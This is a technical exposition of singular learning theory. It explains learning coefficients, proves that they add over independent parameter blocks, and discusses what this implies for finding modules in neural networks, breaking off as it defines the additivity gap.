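# Modularity and the additivity of learning coefficients in neural networks

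## Learning coefficients and redundant parameters

The learning coefficient λ of a statistical model measures how many of its parameters matter to its fit. It comes from singular learning theory, the branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings make the same predictions. When a network's loss is a sum of smaller losses that share no parameters, its learning coefficient is the sum of theirs. Modular networks come close to meeting this condition, and some researchers have argued from this that they should tend to have low learning coefficients.

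### The volume of low-loss parameters

A neural network computes a function that depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A setting of all d parameters is a point w in a d-dimensional parameter space. Training moves w towards settings with lower loss, which measures how badly the network predicts. The population loss L(w) is the average loss over the data distribution, and the training loss L_n(w) is the average over the n training examples.

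Choose a small tolerance ε and collect every point, within some bounded region, whose population loss lies within ε of the minimum. Call the volume of this set V(ε). Watanabe proved that if the loss is real-analytic (equal to its own power series near every point), the volume shrinks according to a single law:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0.

Here c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a whole number between 1 and d. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, called the real log canonical threshold in algebraic geometry, and m is its multiplicity. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) interpret λ in terms of information. When m = 1, each halving of an already small tolerance adds λ bits to the description that specifies the low-loss set.

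For the quadratic loss L(w) = w₁² + … + w_d², the points with loss at most ε fill a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is a constant times ε^(d/2). So λ = d/2 and m = 1, and each parameter contributes 1/2 to λ. A single parameter with the loss w⁴, which is flatter near zero, contributes only 1/4, because the points with loss at most ε form the interval from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), which has length 2ε^(1/4).

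The loss L(w₁, w₂, w₃) = w₁², defined on the cube where each coordinate runs from −1 to 1, does not depend on w₂ or w₃. Its low-loss set is a slab of thickness 2√ε with a face of area 4, so V(ε) = 8√ε and λ = 1/2. Adding more parameters that don't affect the loss would not change λ. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) gives the general form. If N_free of a network's N parameters can vary without changing the loss and the rest enter it quadratically, then λ = ½(N − N_free), so 2λ is the number of parameters that affect the loss.

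The loss w₁²w₂² does not fit that description. It is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so its minimum is a pair of crossing lines. On the unit square, where both parameters run from 0 to 1, the condition w₁²w₂² ≤ ε says that w₁w₂ ≤ √ε. Split the square at w₁ = √ε. To the left of the split every value of w₂ qualifies, which contributes an area of √ε. To the right, w₂ can only go up to √ε/w₁, and integrating that height from w₁ = √ε to w₁ = 1 gives √ε log(1/√ε), or ½√ε log(1/ε). Altogether

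V(ε) = √ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε),

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses the same loss on the larger square from −1 to 1, where the area is four times as great and λ and m are the same. At ε = 0.0001 the formula gives 0.056. The bowl w₁² + w₂² on the same unit square leaves a quarter-disc of area 0.00008, some seven hundred times smaller.

This loss arises in a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, computing w₂w₁x. If the correct output is always zero, the mean squared error is w₁²w₂² times a constant. If the correct output is 3x instead, the zero-loss set becomes the smooth curve w₁w₂ = 3 and the multiplicity drops to 1, while λ stays at 1/2. In other singular models, λ can also change with the data distribution, as Lau and colleagues note.

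### Degeneracy, and why the Hessian misses part of it

A loss is degenerate when some parameter changes leave it unchanged or nearly so, and more degeneracy means a lower λ. A free direction is a direction in parameter space along which the loss stays at its minimum. The slab above has two free directions. The cross also has two at the origin, one along each axis, but after a step along either axis, moving parallel to the other raises the loss.

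Ordinary networks have many free directions. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling all the weights into it and halving all the weights out of it doesn't change the network's output. Levine points out that when all the weights out of a neuron are zero, the weights into it are completely free. These redundancies make it harder to work out a network's algorithm from its weights, which is why Bushnaq and colleagues became interested in them.

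The rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the minimum, does not always count the parameters that matter. It gives the right count for the bowl and the slab, but for w₁²w₂² the Hessian at the origin is entirely zero, so its rank is zero even though the loss depends on both parameters. Carroll (2023), in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, makes this point and proposes the volume exponent as the right notion of dimension. For a loss that is a product of even powers, w₁^(2k₁) w₂^(2k₂) and so on, λ is the smallest of the numbers 1/(2k_j), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. Thus w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = 1/4 and m = 1. Other analytic losses need a change of variables that brings them into product form. Such a change always exists, by a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka, but finding it by hand is feasible only for small models.

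λ does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a smooth, invertible change of parameters multiplies volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, and such a factor cannot change an exponent. λ also has a local version, the local learning coefficient (LLC). The LLC of a minimum w₀ is the exponent obtained by measuring volume only in a ball around w₀, small enough that no other minimum in it is more degenerate. For the cross, the LLC is 1/2 everywhere on the axes, while the local multiplicity is 2 at the origin and 1 elsewhere on the axes.

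### Why a Bayesian posterior favours a low coefficient

A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, which is a probability density over parameter space. After n examples, it multiplies the density at each point w by e^(−nL_n(w)), where the loss L_n(w) is the average negative log-likelihood of the examples. Squared and cross-entropy losses both have this form. Rescaling this product to integrate to 1 gives the posterior. The free energy F_n of a region is minus the logarithm of the region's total weight before rescaling, so a region with lower free energy has a larger share of the posterior.

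Volume enters through one identity. Write K(w) for the excess of the population loss over its minimum. Then

∫ e^(−nK(w)) dw = ∫₀^∞ n e^(−nε) V(ε) dε.

The factor e^(−nε) suppresses tolerances much larger than 1/n, so what the learner in effect weighs is the volume of parameters within about 1/n of the best. Putting V(ε) = c ε^λ into the right-hand side gives a constant times n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n plus a constant. If m exceeds 1, the logarithm in V(ε) subtracts (m−1) log log n. Watanabe's theorem says that these terms survive when the random training loss takes the place of the population loss. In the notation of his later review, *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022), the free energy is

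F_n = nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n,

up to terms that stay bounded as n grows, where L is the training loss at the best parameter. For a bowl-shaped minimum λ = d/2, and the formula reduces to the classical Bayesian information criterion, in which each parameter costs ½ log n.

An ordinary parameter adds one half to the learning coefficient. If two minima have equal loss and m = 1, but their coefficients differ by this amount, the ratio of their posterior weights grows like √n. With a million examples, the more degenerate minimum has about a thousand times the posterior weight of the other, up to constant factors. Levine adds that the Bayesian learner's expected prediction error is λ/n to leading order, provided the model can represent the truth exactly, so the favoured solutions also predict best.

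Loss eventually matters more than degeneracy as n grows, because nL grows faster than λ log n. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this tradeoff. If one minimum has a loss higher by 0.001 and a coefficient lower by 5, the first two terms of the formula favour it until n reaches roughly 55,000, after which the posterior moves to the minimum with lower loss.

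The LLC of a trained network has to be estimated by sampling. Lau and colleagues run gradient descent with added random noise from the trained parameters w₀, using a quadratic penalty to keep the run close to them. Their estimate is n/log n times the amount by which the average training loss along the run exceeds the loss at w₀. This is a local version of the method Watanabe gave in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012).

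### Gradient descent is a further assumption

Large networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly steps downhill on the loss of a small random batch of examples, rather than by Bayesian updating. Levine says that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and that its bearing on gradient descent is a central open question. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, sees little a priori reason for such methods to favor singular solutions, but notes growing empirical evidence that they do.

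One way to close the gap is to treat the randomness of the batches as thermal noise, so that SGD approximately samples from the posterior. The review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) limits this resemblance to special cases, such as when the noise is about equally strong in all directions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) also requires batches much smaller than the dataset, gradient statistics that vary slowly across parameter space, and nonzero noise in every direction. The last requirement fails in exactly the free directions that lower λ. Moving along them leaves the output unchanged on every training example, so each example's gradient is zero along them, and so is the batch noise.

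Larsson makes some progress by artificially adding equal noise in all directions. For a very small learning rate and a start at zero loss, Larsson derives a candidate for the limiting motion, which drifts towards more degenerate parts of the zero-loss set. With the loss w₁²w₂², a particle that starts on one axis should wander along it until it reaches the origin, and stay there. Larsson has not proved that the real process converges to this limit, and the method needs an analytic loss, which ReLU networks do not have.

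Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR10 image dataset. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were associated with lower estimated LLCs and higher test accuracy, even though most runs reached zero training loss. They could not calibrate these estimates because the true LLC of such a network is unknown, but the same estimator was accurate on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where exact values are known. The results are also consistent with SGD tending toward solutions with low λ, but they do not show that the training settings act on λ itself rather than on something correlated with it.

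### Behavioural loss and the effective parameter count

λ has other limitations as a tool for studying what a particular network computes. Two parameter settings can have the same loss but make different mistakes. In practice, training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, at a point where the LLC is undefined. The limit ε → 0 also counts only exact redundancy, even though two networks that differ by a little noise are the same for most purposes.

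Bushnaq and colleagues deal with the first two by changing the loss. Their behavioural loss takes the network under study, with parameters θ₀, as the reference, and scores any other setting θ by the mean squared difference between the two networks' outputs on the training data:

L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x)‖².

The behavioural loss is zero at θ₀ whether or not training has finished, and it is zero elsewhere only if the network's outputs match those at θ₀ on every training input. Its LLC can be lower than that of the training loss. Bushnaq and colleagues claim it cannot, on the grounds that agreeing in function is a stricter demand than agreeing in score. That is true of exact agreement, but it does not determine the exponents. For example, suppose a network outputs w² and the only target is −1. The training loss is lowest at w = 0 and rises around it as 2w² + w⁴, which gives a coefficient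 of 1/2, while the behavioural loss is w⁴, which gives a coefficient of 1/4.

For the third difficulty they stop short of the limit and read the exponent at a chosen loss cutoff ε, the loss difference below which two settings count as the same:

λ(ε) = ε · d/dε log V(ε).

The learning coefficient at a loss cutoff ε is the slope of log V against log ε, where V is the volume of parameter space with loss below ε. The effective parameter count N_eff(ε) is twice this slope, computed for the behavioural loss near the reference network. The paper describes the choice of ε as an open problem and suggests basing it on the question being studied. For networks trained on the same task from different random starts, for example, ε might be the spread in loss between runs.

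The paper's example of how the answer can change with ε is a single parameter with loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is much smaller than 1. Both terms equal c⁴ at w = c, so the behaviour changes near ε = c⁴. Well above that, the quartic term dominates, so V(ε) ≈ 2ε^(1/4) and λ(ε) ≈ 1/4. Well below it, the quadratic term dominates, so V(ε) ≈ 2√ε/c and λ(ε) ≈ 1/2. The paper instead gives the change at c^(1/4) and a volume of 2√ε/c² below it. For c = 0.1, the change comes near ε = 0.0001, not near 0.56 as the paper's formula implies. At ε = 0.01, which is between those two values, solving for V exactly gives λ(ε) = 0.26, so the parameter counts as about half a parameter. By ε = 0.000001, it counts as 0.99 of a parameter.

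At a finite cutoff, the multiplicity also affects the effective parameter count. For w₁²w₂² on the unit square, the slope at cutoff ε is ½ − 1/(2 + log 1/ε). At ε = 0.0001 the slope is 0.41, which gives an effective parameter count of 0.82, compared with 1 in the limit. The count converges slowly and is still 0.93 at ε = 10⁻¹².

### Modules

Informally, a module is a part of a network whose internal computation depends little on the rest. In a network that reads street scenes, for example, one group of neurons might work out the colour of a traffic light while another estimates the distance to the car ahead, with few or no signals passing between them. People who try to reverse-engineer networks would like to find modules so that they can study each one separately. Modules are hard to find because the weights are not labelled by module, and a module need not coincide with a layer or any other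 obvious group of neurons.

The loss might reveal a network's modules. If two modules share no parameters and their errors add, the freedom to change one module's parameters without raising the loss doesn't depend on how the other is set, and the learning coefficient λ of the pair is exactly the sum of the two modules' coefficients. If one module feeds the other, a change that was harmless inside the first may disrupt the second, so some of that freedom may be lost. If this happens generally, a learner that favours low λ would tend to favour modules, and measuring how the freedom in one part of a network depends on another could show where the boundaries between modules lie. Both possibilities need more support than the sum rule provides, because it doesn't establish whether the sum is lower than the coefficient the same parameters would have if they interacted.

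## The theorem that learning coefficients add over independent blocks

Split the parameters of a network into two blocks, w and u, with no parameter in common, and let K be the excess of the loss over its minimum. The blocks are independent when K is a function of one plus a function of the other:

K(w, u) = K₁(w) + K₂(u).

Write λ₁ and m₁ for the learning coefficient and multiplicity of K₁, and λ₂ and m₂ for those of K₂. If K₁ and K₂ are analytic and never negative, both reach zero, and the prior is a product φ₁(w)φ₂(u), then

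λ = λ₁ + λ₂ and m = m₁ + m₂ − 1.

Under a product prior, any allowed value of w can occur with any allowed value of u, so the condition on signs doesn't exclude any loss of the form A(w) + B(u). The minimum of such a loss is min A + min B. Subtracting it leaves K₁ + K₂, where K₁ = A − min A and K₂ = B − min B are never negative and both reach zero.

### Proof by factorising an integral

Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves the theorem with the integral

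Z(n) = ∫∫ e^(−nK(w,u)) φ₁(w) φ₂(u) dw du.

Minus its logarithm is the free energy from the previous section, with K in place of the training loss, so

log Z(n) = −λ log n + (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

Only one pair (λ, m) can fit this expansion, because log n and log log n both grow without limit, at different rates.

Now put K = K₁ + K₂ into the integral. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the integrand is a function of w times a function of u, and the double integral is a product of two single ones:

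Z(n) = (∫ e^(−nK₁(w)) φ₁(w) dw) · (∫ e^(−nK₂(u)) φ₂(u) du) = Z₁(n) Z₂(n).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each of the two logarithms has an expansion of the same form, and adding them gives

log Z(n) = −(λ₁ + λ₂) log n + (m₁ + m₂ − 2) log log n + a bounded term.

Comparing this with the expansion of log Z(n) above gives λ = λ₁ + λ₂ and m − 1 = (m₁ − 1) + (m₂ − 1), which proves the theorem. The rule m = m₁ + m₂ − 1 subtracts 1 because the powers of the logarithm add, and each power is one less than the corresponding multiplicity. For k independent blocks, λ is the sum of the k coefficients, and m is the sum of the k multiplicities minus (k − 1). The bowl w₁² + … + w_d² consists of d one-parameter blocks, each with coefficient 1/2, so this recovers its learning coefficient of d/2.

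The same argument works for the local learning coefficient, with each block confined to a small neighbourhood of its own minimum.

The equation Z = Z₁Z₂ is exact at every n, which is useful in practice. The quadratic penalty in Lau and colleagues' LLC estimator is always a sum over blocks, so if the training loss is also a sum over blocks, the sampling distribution factorises and the average excess losses add. Apart from sampling error, the estimates for independent blocks therefore add at any sample size, even one too small for the estimates to be accurate.

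### The same result from volumes

The theorem also follows directly from the definition of λ as a volume exponent. Let V₁(ε) be the volume of w-settings with K₁ ≤ ε, and V₂(ε) the volume of u-settings with K₂ ≤ ε. If both losses are at most ε/2, their sum is at most ε. Conversely, if the sum is at most ε, then each loss is at most ε, because the other one cannot be negative. Hence

V₁(ε/2) V₂(ε/2) ≤ V(ε) ≤ V₁(ε) V₂(ε).

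The product on the right behaves like a constant times ε^(λ₁+λ₂) (log 1/ε)^(m₁+m₂−2). The product on the left behaves the same way with a smaller constant, since halving ε multiplies ε^(λ₁+λ₂) by a fixed number and barely changes log 1/ε. V(ε) lies between them, so it has the same exponents.

The constant takes a little more work. For a given value t of K₂, the first block may use up to ε − t, so V(ε) is the integral of V₁(ε − t) against the rate at which V₂ grows with t. When V₁ = c₁ε^λ₁ and V₂ = c₂ε^λ₂, the result is

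V(ε) = c₁c₂ · Γ(λ₁+1) Γ(λ₂+1) / Γ(λ₁+λ₂+1) · ε^(λ₁+λ₂),

where Γ is the gamma function, the extension of the factorial to fractions.

Learning coefficients can add even if the prior is not exactly a product. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, shows that if a prior is positive at a minimum, replacing it with a constant does not change the local coefficient there. Like a smooth change of coordinates, such a prior changes nearby volumes only by bounded factors. Mild correlations between w and u in the prior are therefore harmless, but a hard constraint that links them can change the coefficient. With one parameter in each block, the loss w² + u² has λ = 1 on a square. If the allowed region is instead |u| ≤ w², the low-loss set is a pair of thin cusps with area close to (4/3)ε^(3/2), and λ rises to 3/2, although the loss is still a sum.

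### Two examples

Suppose the loss is a² + b⁴, with a and b as blocks of one parameter each. The learning coefficients of a² and b⁴ are 1/2 and 1/4, so the theorem gives λ = 3/4 and m = 1. We can check this by substituting a = √ε x and b = ε^(1/4) y. The condition a² + b⁴ ≤ ε becomes x² + y⁴ ≤ 1, and the change of variables multiplies areas by ε^(3/4). The region x² + y⁴ ≤ 1 has area about 3.50, so the original region has area about 3.50 ε^(3/4). The gamma-function formula gives the same constant.

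*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives a third way to get 3/4. It plots the exponents of each term as a point in the plane, here (2, 0) for a² and (0, 4) for b⁴. The diagonal through the origin crosses the line between these points at (4/3, 4/3), and λ is the reciprocal of that coordinate, 3/4. This works for a² + b⁴ as written, but some polynomials need a change of coordinates first.

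The second example puts two of the crosses from the previous section side by side:

K = w₁²w₂² + u₁²u₂².

Each cross has learning coefficient λ = 1/2 and multiplicity m = 2, so the pair has λ = 1 and m = 3. Four ordinary parameters would have λ = 2.

The multiplicity of 3 occurs at the origin, where all four parameters are zero. If w₁, u₁ and u₂ are zero but w₂ is not, the w-block has local multiplicity 1 and the u-block has 2, so the two blocks together have 2. If only one parameter in each block is zero, the local multiplicity is 1. The local coefficient is 1 at all of these points.

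When every parameter is between 0 and 1, the volume can be computed exactly. At ε = 0.0001 it is 0.0026, which lies between the volume proof's bounds of 0.0018 and 0.0031. For very small ε the volume approaches (π/16) ε (log 1/ε)², but at ε = 0.0001 this leading term is only 0.0017.

The same example shows that coefficients measured at a finite loss cutoff need not add exactly. At ε = 0.0001, the slope of log V against log ε is 0.411 for each cross and 0.827 for the pair, slightly more than the sum of 0.822. The difference vanishes as ε goes to zero, but it means that Bushnaq and colleagues' effective parameter count is only approximately additive, even for independent blocks.

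### The factor of two in Lin's version

Lin states the theorem for ideals, and the numbers in that version are twice as large. The ideal generated by functions f₁, …, f_r is the set of all combinations h₁f₁ + … + h_rf_r with analytic coefficients h. It keeps track of the equations f₁ = 0, …, f_r = 0 without favouring one way of writing them. Lin defines the threshold of the ideal through the integral

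ζ(z) = ∫ (f₁² + … + f_r²)^(−z/2) φ dw.

This integral is finite for small z and first becomes infinite at the threshold. The learning coefficient λ of the loss K = f₁² + … + f_r² comes from the same integral with K^(−z) as the integrand, which first becomes infinite at half that value of z. The threshold of the ideal is therefore 2λ, with the same multiplicity, as Graziani (2026) explains in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*.

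For example, the ideal generated by a single parameter w has threshold 1, while the loss w² has λ = 1/2. More generally, *Singular learning theory for factor analysis* (Drton, Gross and colleagues, 2025) shows that c coordinates generate an ideal with threshold c, which corresponds to a loss with c quadratic parameters and λ = c/2. The factor of two does not affect the theorem, because λ = λ₁ + λ₂ still holds when both sides are doubled, but it matters when comparing numbers between papers.

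### Products of losses

Lin's proposition also covers the product K₁(w)K₂(u), whose coefficient is the smaller of λ₁ and λ₂. Its multiplicity is that of the factor with the smaller coefficient, or m₁ + m₂ if λ₁ = λ₂.

The proof again separates an integral, this time ζ(z) = ∫ K^(−z) φ. As z increases, ζ(z) first becomes infinite at z = λ, and near that point it grows like 1/(λ − z)^m. For a product of losses, the integral is ζ₁(z)ζ₂(z), which becomes infinite as soon as one factor does. If the other factor is still finite there, it is also positive, so it cannot cancel the divergence. If both factors diverge at the same z, the exponents m₁ and m₂ add.

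A sum is small only if both terms are small, whereas a product is small if either factor is. This is why a² + b⁴ has coefficient 3/4 and a²b⁴ has coefficient 1/4. The cross w₁²w₂² is the product of two one-parameter losses, each with coefficient 1/2, so the product rule gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2 without the area calculation of the previous section.

### Why the rule for complex functions has a cap

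Algebraic geometry has a rule for the log canonical thresholds of sums that appears to contradict the theorem. Most of that literature concerns complex functions. The threshold of a complex function f at a zero is the largest c such that |f|^(−2s) has a finite integral near that zero for every s < c. If f(x) and g(y) share no variables, geometers call f + g a sum of Thom–Sebastiani type, a term *F-thresholds and test ideals of Thom-Sebastiani type polynomials* (2020) uses for polynomials of this form. The threshold of f + g is the sum of the two thresholds or 1, whichever is smaller.

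*Reading the log canonical threshold of a plane curve singularity* (2024) gives the log canonical threshold of a sum of powers x₁^b₁ + … + x_n^b_n as the smaller of 1 and 1/b₁ + … + 1/b_n. The paper notes that it corrects two earlier published statements of this formula, which omitted the cap of 1.

The cap comes from zeros that exist only over the complex numbers. The only real zero of x² + y² + z² is the origin, but its complex zeros, such as (1, i, 0), form a surface of one complex dimension less than the space. Near a typical point of this surface, the function behaves like a single complex coordinate t. The integral of |t|^(−2s) over a small disc is 2π∫ r^(1−2s) dr, which is infinite once s reaches 1, so the complex threshold cannot exceed 1 however many squares one adds. This cap does not apply over the real numbers, where there is no such surface. *Real log canonical thresholds and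 real log canonical thresholds with signs* (Jaudon, 2026) uses this function as an example and finds a complex threshold of 1 and a real threshold of 3/2. The real value is the learning coefficient of a bowl with three parameters.

The cap does not apply to nonnegative functions because they cannot cancel each other. If K₁(w) + K₂(u) = 0 and neither term is negative, then both are zero, so each additional independent block adds another requirement. A complex sum f + g, however, also vanishes wherever f = −g, which is one equation no matter how many variables there are.

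The thresholds of real functions do not always add. For x² + y² − z², adding the thresholds of x² + y² and z² would give 1 + 1/2 = 3/2. But x² + y² can cancel z², which produces a cone of zeros, and near the cone the function behaves like one real coordinate, so its real threshold is 1. Saito (2007) shows in *On real log canonical thresholds* that, in general, the real threshold can exceed 1 only if the real zero set has at least two dimensions fewer than the space around it.

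Another complex rule has no cap and is closer to Lin's. According to *IMPANGA lecture notes on log canonical thresholds* (2011), the thresholds of complex ideals in separate variables add. The zeros of the ideal generated by f and g are the points where both f = 0 and g = 0, so cancellation between f and g creates no new zeros. For real f and g, the single function f² + g² is also zero only where f and g are both zero.

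### Losses that separate up to constant factors

Exact separation is more than the theorem needs. Suppose two nonnegative losses K and K′ satisfy

c K′ ≤ K ≤ C K′

for some positive constants c and C. Then they have the same λ and the same m. Every point with K′ ≤ ε/C has K ≤ ε, and every point with K ≤ ε has K′ ≤ ε/c. The low-loss volume of K at ε therefore lies between the volumes of K′ at ε/C and at ε/c, and rescaling ε by a constant does not change an exponent. The inequality only has to hold near the points of zero loss. Taking K′ = K₁ + K₂ extends the additivity theorem to every loss that stays within constant factors of a separated one.

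The loss w⁴ + w²u² + u⁴, for example, is not a function of w plus a function of u. But w²u² is at most half of w⁴ + u⁴, so the loss lies between 1 and 1.5 times w⁴ + u⁴ and has the same learning coefficient, λ = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. A formula of Saito gives the same value. If the lowest-degree part of a function of n real variables has degree d and vanishes only at the origin, the threshold there is n/d, which is 2/4 for this loss.

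If we have only one side of the inequality, K ≤ C K′, then K has at least as much low-loss volume as K′ up to rescaling, so the learning coefficient of K is no larger than that of K′.

Lin uses the comparison to replace likelihood-based losses with sums of squares. For a model that assigns probabilities p₁, …, p_k to k outcomes whose true probabilities q₁, …, q_k are all positive, the excess loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ). When each pᵢ is close to qᵢ, the divergence is within constant factors of Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)², because −log t + t − 1 is within constant factors of (t − 1)² for t near 1. One can therefore test for separation on the squared differences, where separation is usually easier to see.

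### Which networks qualify

The simplest case is a network with separate outputs and squared error. Suppose the street-scene network predicts the colour of the traffic light in one group of outputs, using weights w, and the distance to the car ahead in another, using weights u. Squared error is a sum over outputs, so the loss is exactly A(w) + B(u). This holds even if the two modules read the same image and colour and distance are strongly correlated in the data. The behavioural loss also splits into a term in w and a term in u, for the same reason.

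Networks that output probabilities qualify if their likelihood factorises, meaning that

p(y₁, y₂ | x, w, u) = p₁(y₁ | x, w) · p₂(y₂ | x, u).

The loss is the average of −log p, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the model's probabilities need to factorise. The loss still separates if y₁ and y₂ depend on each other in the real data, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Two classifiers with separate softmax layers, which convert scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by their total, satisfy the condition. If both sets of scores enter one softmax as competing options, the shared total generally couples w and u. One exception is a joint softmax over pairs of labels in which each pair's score is the sum of one score from each module, since the exponentials and their total then both factorise.

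Many networks add their modules' outputs together instead, and then the data matter. Let e₁(x; w) be the difference between the first module's output and its correct contribution, and e₂(x; u) the same for the second module. Write E for the average over the data and ‖e‖² for E[e²]. The loss is

K = E[(e₁ + e₂)²] = ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖² + 2E[e₁e₂].

Without the last term this would be K₁ + K₂, with K₁ = ‖e₁‖² and K₂ = ‖e₂‖². Suppose there is a number ρ < 1 such that, for all w and u near the minimum,

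|E[e₁e₂]| ≤ ρ ‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖.

Since (‖e₁‖ − ‖e₂‖)² is never negative, 2‖e₁‖‖e₂‖ is at most ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖². The cross term therefore lies between −ρ(K₁ + K₂) and +ρ(K₁ + K₂), and

(1 − ρ)(K₁ + K₂) ≤ K ≤ (1 + ρ)(K₁ + K₂).

Both factors are positive, so the comparison principle applies and the coefficients add. The same ρ must satisfy the condition for every nearby pair of errors. Moving closer to the minimum doesn't make the condition easier to satisfy, because shrinking e₁ and e₂ changes both sides in the same proportion.

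If no ρ below 1 works, the lower bound no longer holds, but the upper bound K ≤ 2(K₁ + K₂) always does. So when the modules' outputs add, λ is at most λ₁ + λ₂, however much their errors overlap.

A result by Aoyagi helps find such a ρ. Suppose a network's error is a polynomial in the input, with coefficients that depend on the parameters, and the input has a continuous positive density on some region. The expected squared error is then within constant factors of the sum of the squared coefficients. These constants are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of a matrix whose entries are the average products of the terms, such as E[x · x²]. So if the errors of two modules involve different powers of the input, the loss separates up to constant factors.

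Whether a network's blocks are independent can depend on the data. One example is a network with weights w and u that computes wx + ux², where the correct output is zero. If x is uniform between −1 and 1, then E[x · x²] = 0, so the blocks are exactly independent and λ = 1. If the data contain only x = 0 and x = 1, then x² = x on every example, so the same network's loss is proportional to (w + u)² and λ = 1/2.

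Giving the modules statistically independent inputs does not guarantee separation either. If the modules have adjustable constants b₁ and b₂, raising b₁ and lowering b₂ by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. The two errors are then exact opposites, so ρ can't be below 1. Separation holds if only one module has a constant and the other's error always averages to zero.

A value of ρ just below 1 is enough for learning coefficients to add in the limit of small loss, but it may be of little use at a practical loss cutoff. Take the network wx₁ + ux₂, again with correct output zero, and inputs of mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.99. Its loss is w² + u² + 1.98wu, so ρ = 0.99 and λ = 1. Let both weights run from −1 to 1. At a cutoff of 0.0001, the low-loss set is a thin ellipse inside this square, and the effective parameter count is 2. At a cutoff of 0.1, the ellipse is so long that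 the square cuts off its ends, leaving nearly a strip along the line w = −u. The effective parameter count is then about 1, although w and u each count as one parameter when the other is held at zero.

### Separation after a change of coordinates

A loss may separate into blocks in one set of coordinates and not in another. For example, (w + u)² + (w − u)⁴ is not a sum over blocks in w and u, but in the coordinates s = w + u and t = w − u it becomes s² + t⁴, so λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Since λ does not depend on the coordinates, this is also its value for the original parameters. However, it must be computed by adding the coefficients for s and t. Holding u at zero gives w² + w⁴, and holding w at zero gives u² + u⁴. Each has coefficient 1/2, so adding the coefficients for w and u would wrongly give 1.

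Aoyagi uses a change of coordinates of this kind on deep linear networks, whose layers multiply by a matrix and add a vector of constants called biases. The smallest example has one unit per layer and computes

a₁(a₂x + b₂) + b₁ = a₁a₂x + (a₁b₂ + b₁).

If the correct output is zero and x is not constant, the loss is within constant factors of (a₁a₂)² + (a₁b₂ + b₁)². The weight a₁ appears in both terms, so the weights and biases are not independent. Replacing b₁ with b = b₁ + a₁b₂, an easily inverted change that preserves volume, turns the loss into (a₁a₂)² + b², which no longer depends on b₂. The first term contributes λ = 1/2 and m = 2, and the second contributes λ = 1/2 and m = 1, so together they give λ = 1 and m = 2. For networks of any width and depth, the same step shows that biases add half the number of output units to the coefficient of the weights. However, b mixes parameters from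 both layers, so it does not correspond to an identifiable part of the network.

The change of coordinates need not be smooth. Jaudon proves that the threshold of an analytic function stays the same under any invertible change of coordinates that stretches and shrinks distances by bounded factors, and such a change can have kinks.

A loss separates easily when any choice of coordinates is allowed. Graziani studies fully connected networks whose activation functions are powers. Let k be the largest rank attained by the derivative of the map from a network's parameters to the function it computes. Near a parameter setting where the rank is k, there are coordinates in which the squared error is within constant factors of x₁² + … + x_k², with all other coordinates free. The loss then separates completely into k blocks of one parameter each, and the local coefficient is k/2. This holds at almost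 every parameter setting, even though the network is fully connected. So finding coordinates in which a loss separates is not evidence of modules. The blocks describe parts of a network only if they are sets of its actual weights, or of coordinates that one can tie to its parts for some other reason.

### What the theorem leaves open

Additivity is an equality about a single network, so it does not rank networks with independent blocks against networks whose blocks interact.

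With two parameters, a separated loss can have a higher or lower λ than one that is not separated. The separated loss w² + u² has λ = 1, higher than the λ = 1/2 of the interacting loss w²u². The separated loss w⁴ + u⁴ has λ = 1/2, lower than the λ = 3/4 of (w + u)² + (w − u)⁴, which is not separated in w and u.

The two can also be equal, as a formula of Drton and colleagues for factor analysis shows. Factor analysis is a statistical model that explains correlations among observed variables by a smaller number of hidden factors. With one factor and p variables, the model has p noise variances and p weights that link the variables to the factor. If the variables are in fact uncorrelated, the learning coefficient is 3p/4 for almost every choice of the true variances. One could fit a single one-factor model to ten such variables, or divide them into two groups of five and fit a separate one-factor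 model to each. Both options have 20 parameters and can represent the truth. In the single model, all ten weights interact through the shared factor, and λ = 30/4 = 7.5. The two separate models have coefficients of 15/4 each, so by the additivity theorem their combined coefficient is also 7.5.

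## What interaction between blocks does to the coefficient

When two blocks of parameters interact, the learning coefficient of the pair can be lower or higher than the sum of their separate coefficients. Take a parameter setting (w*, u*) with zero excess loss. Let λ₁ be the local coefficient of K(w, u*), where only the first block varies, λ₂ that of K(w*, u), where only the second varies, and λ the local coefficient when both vary. The additivity gap is

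gap = λ − (λ₁ + λ₂).

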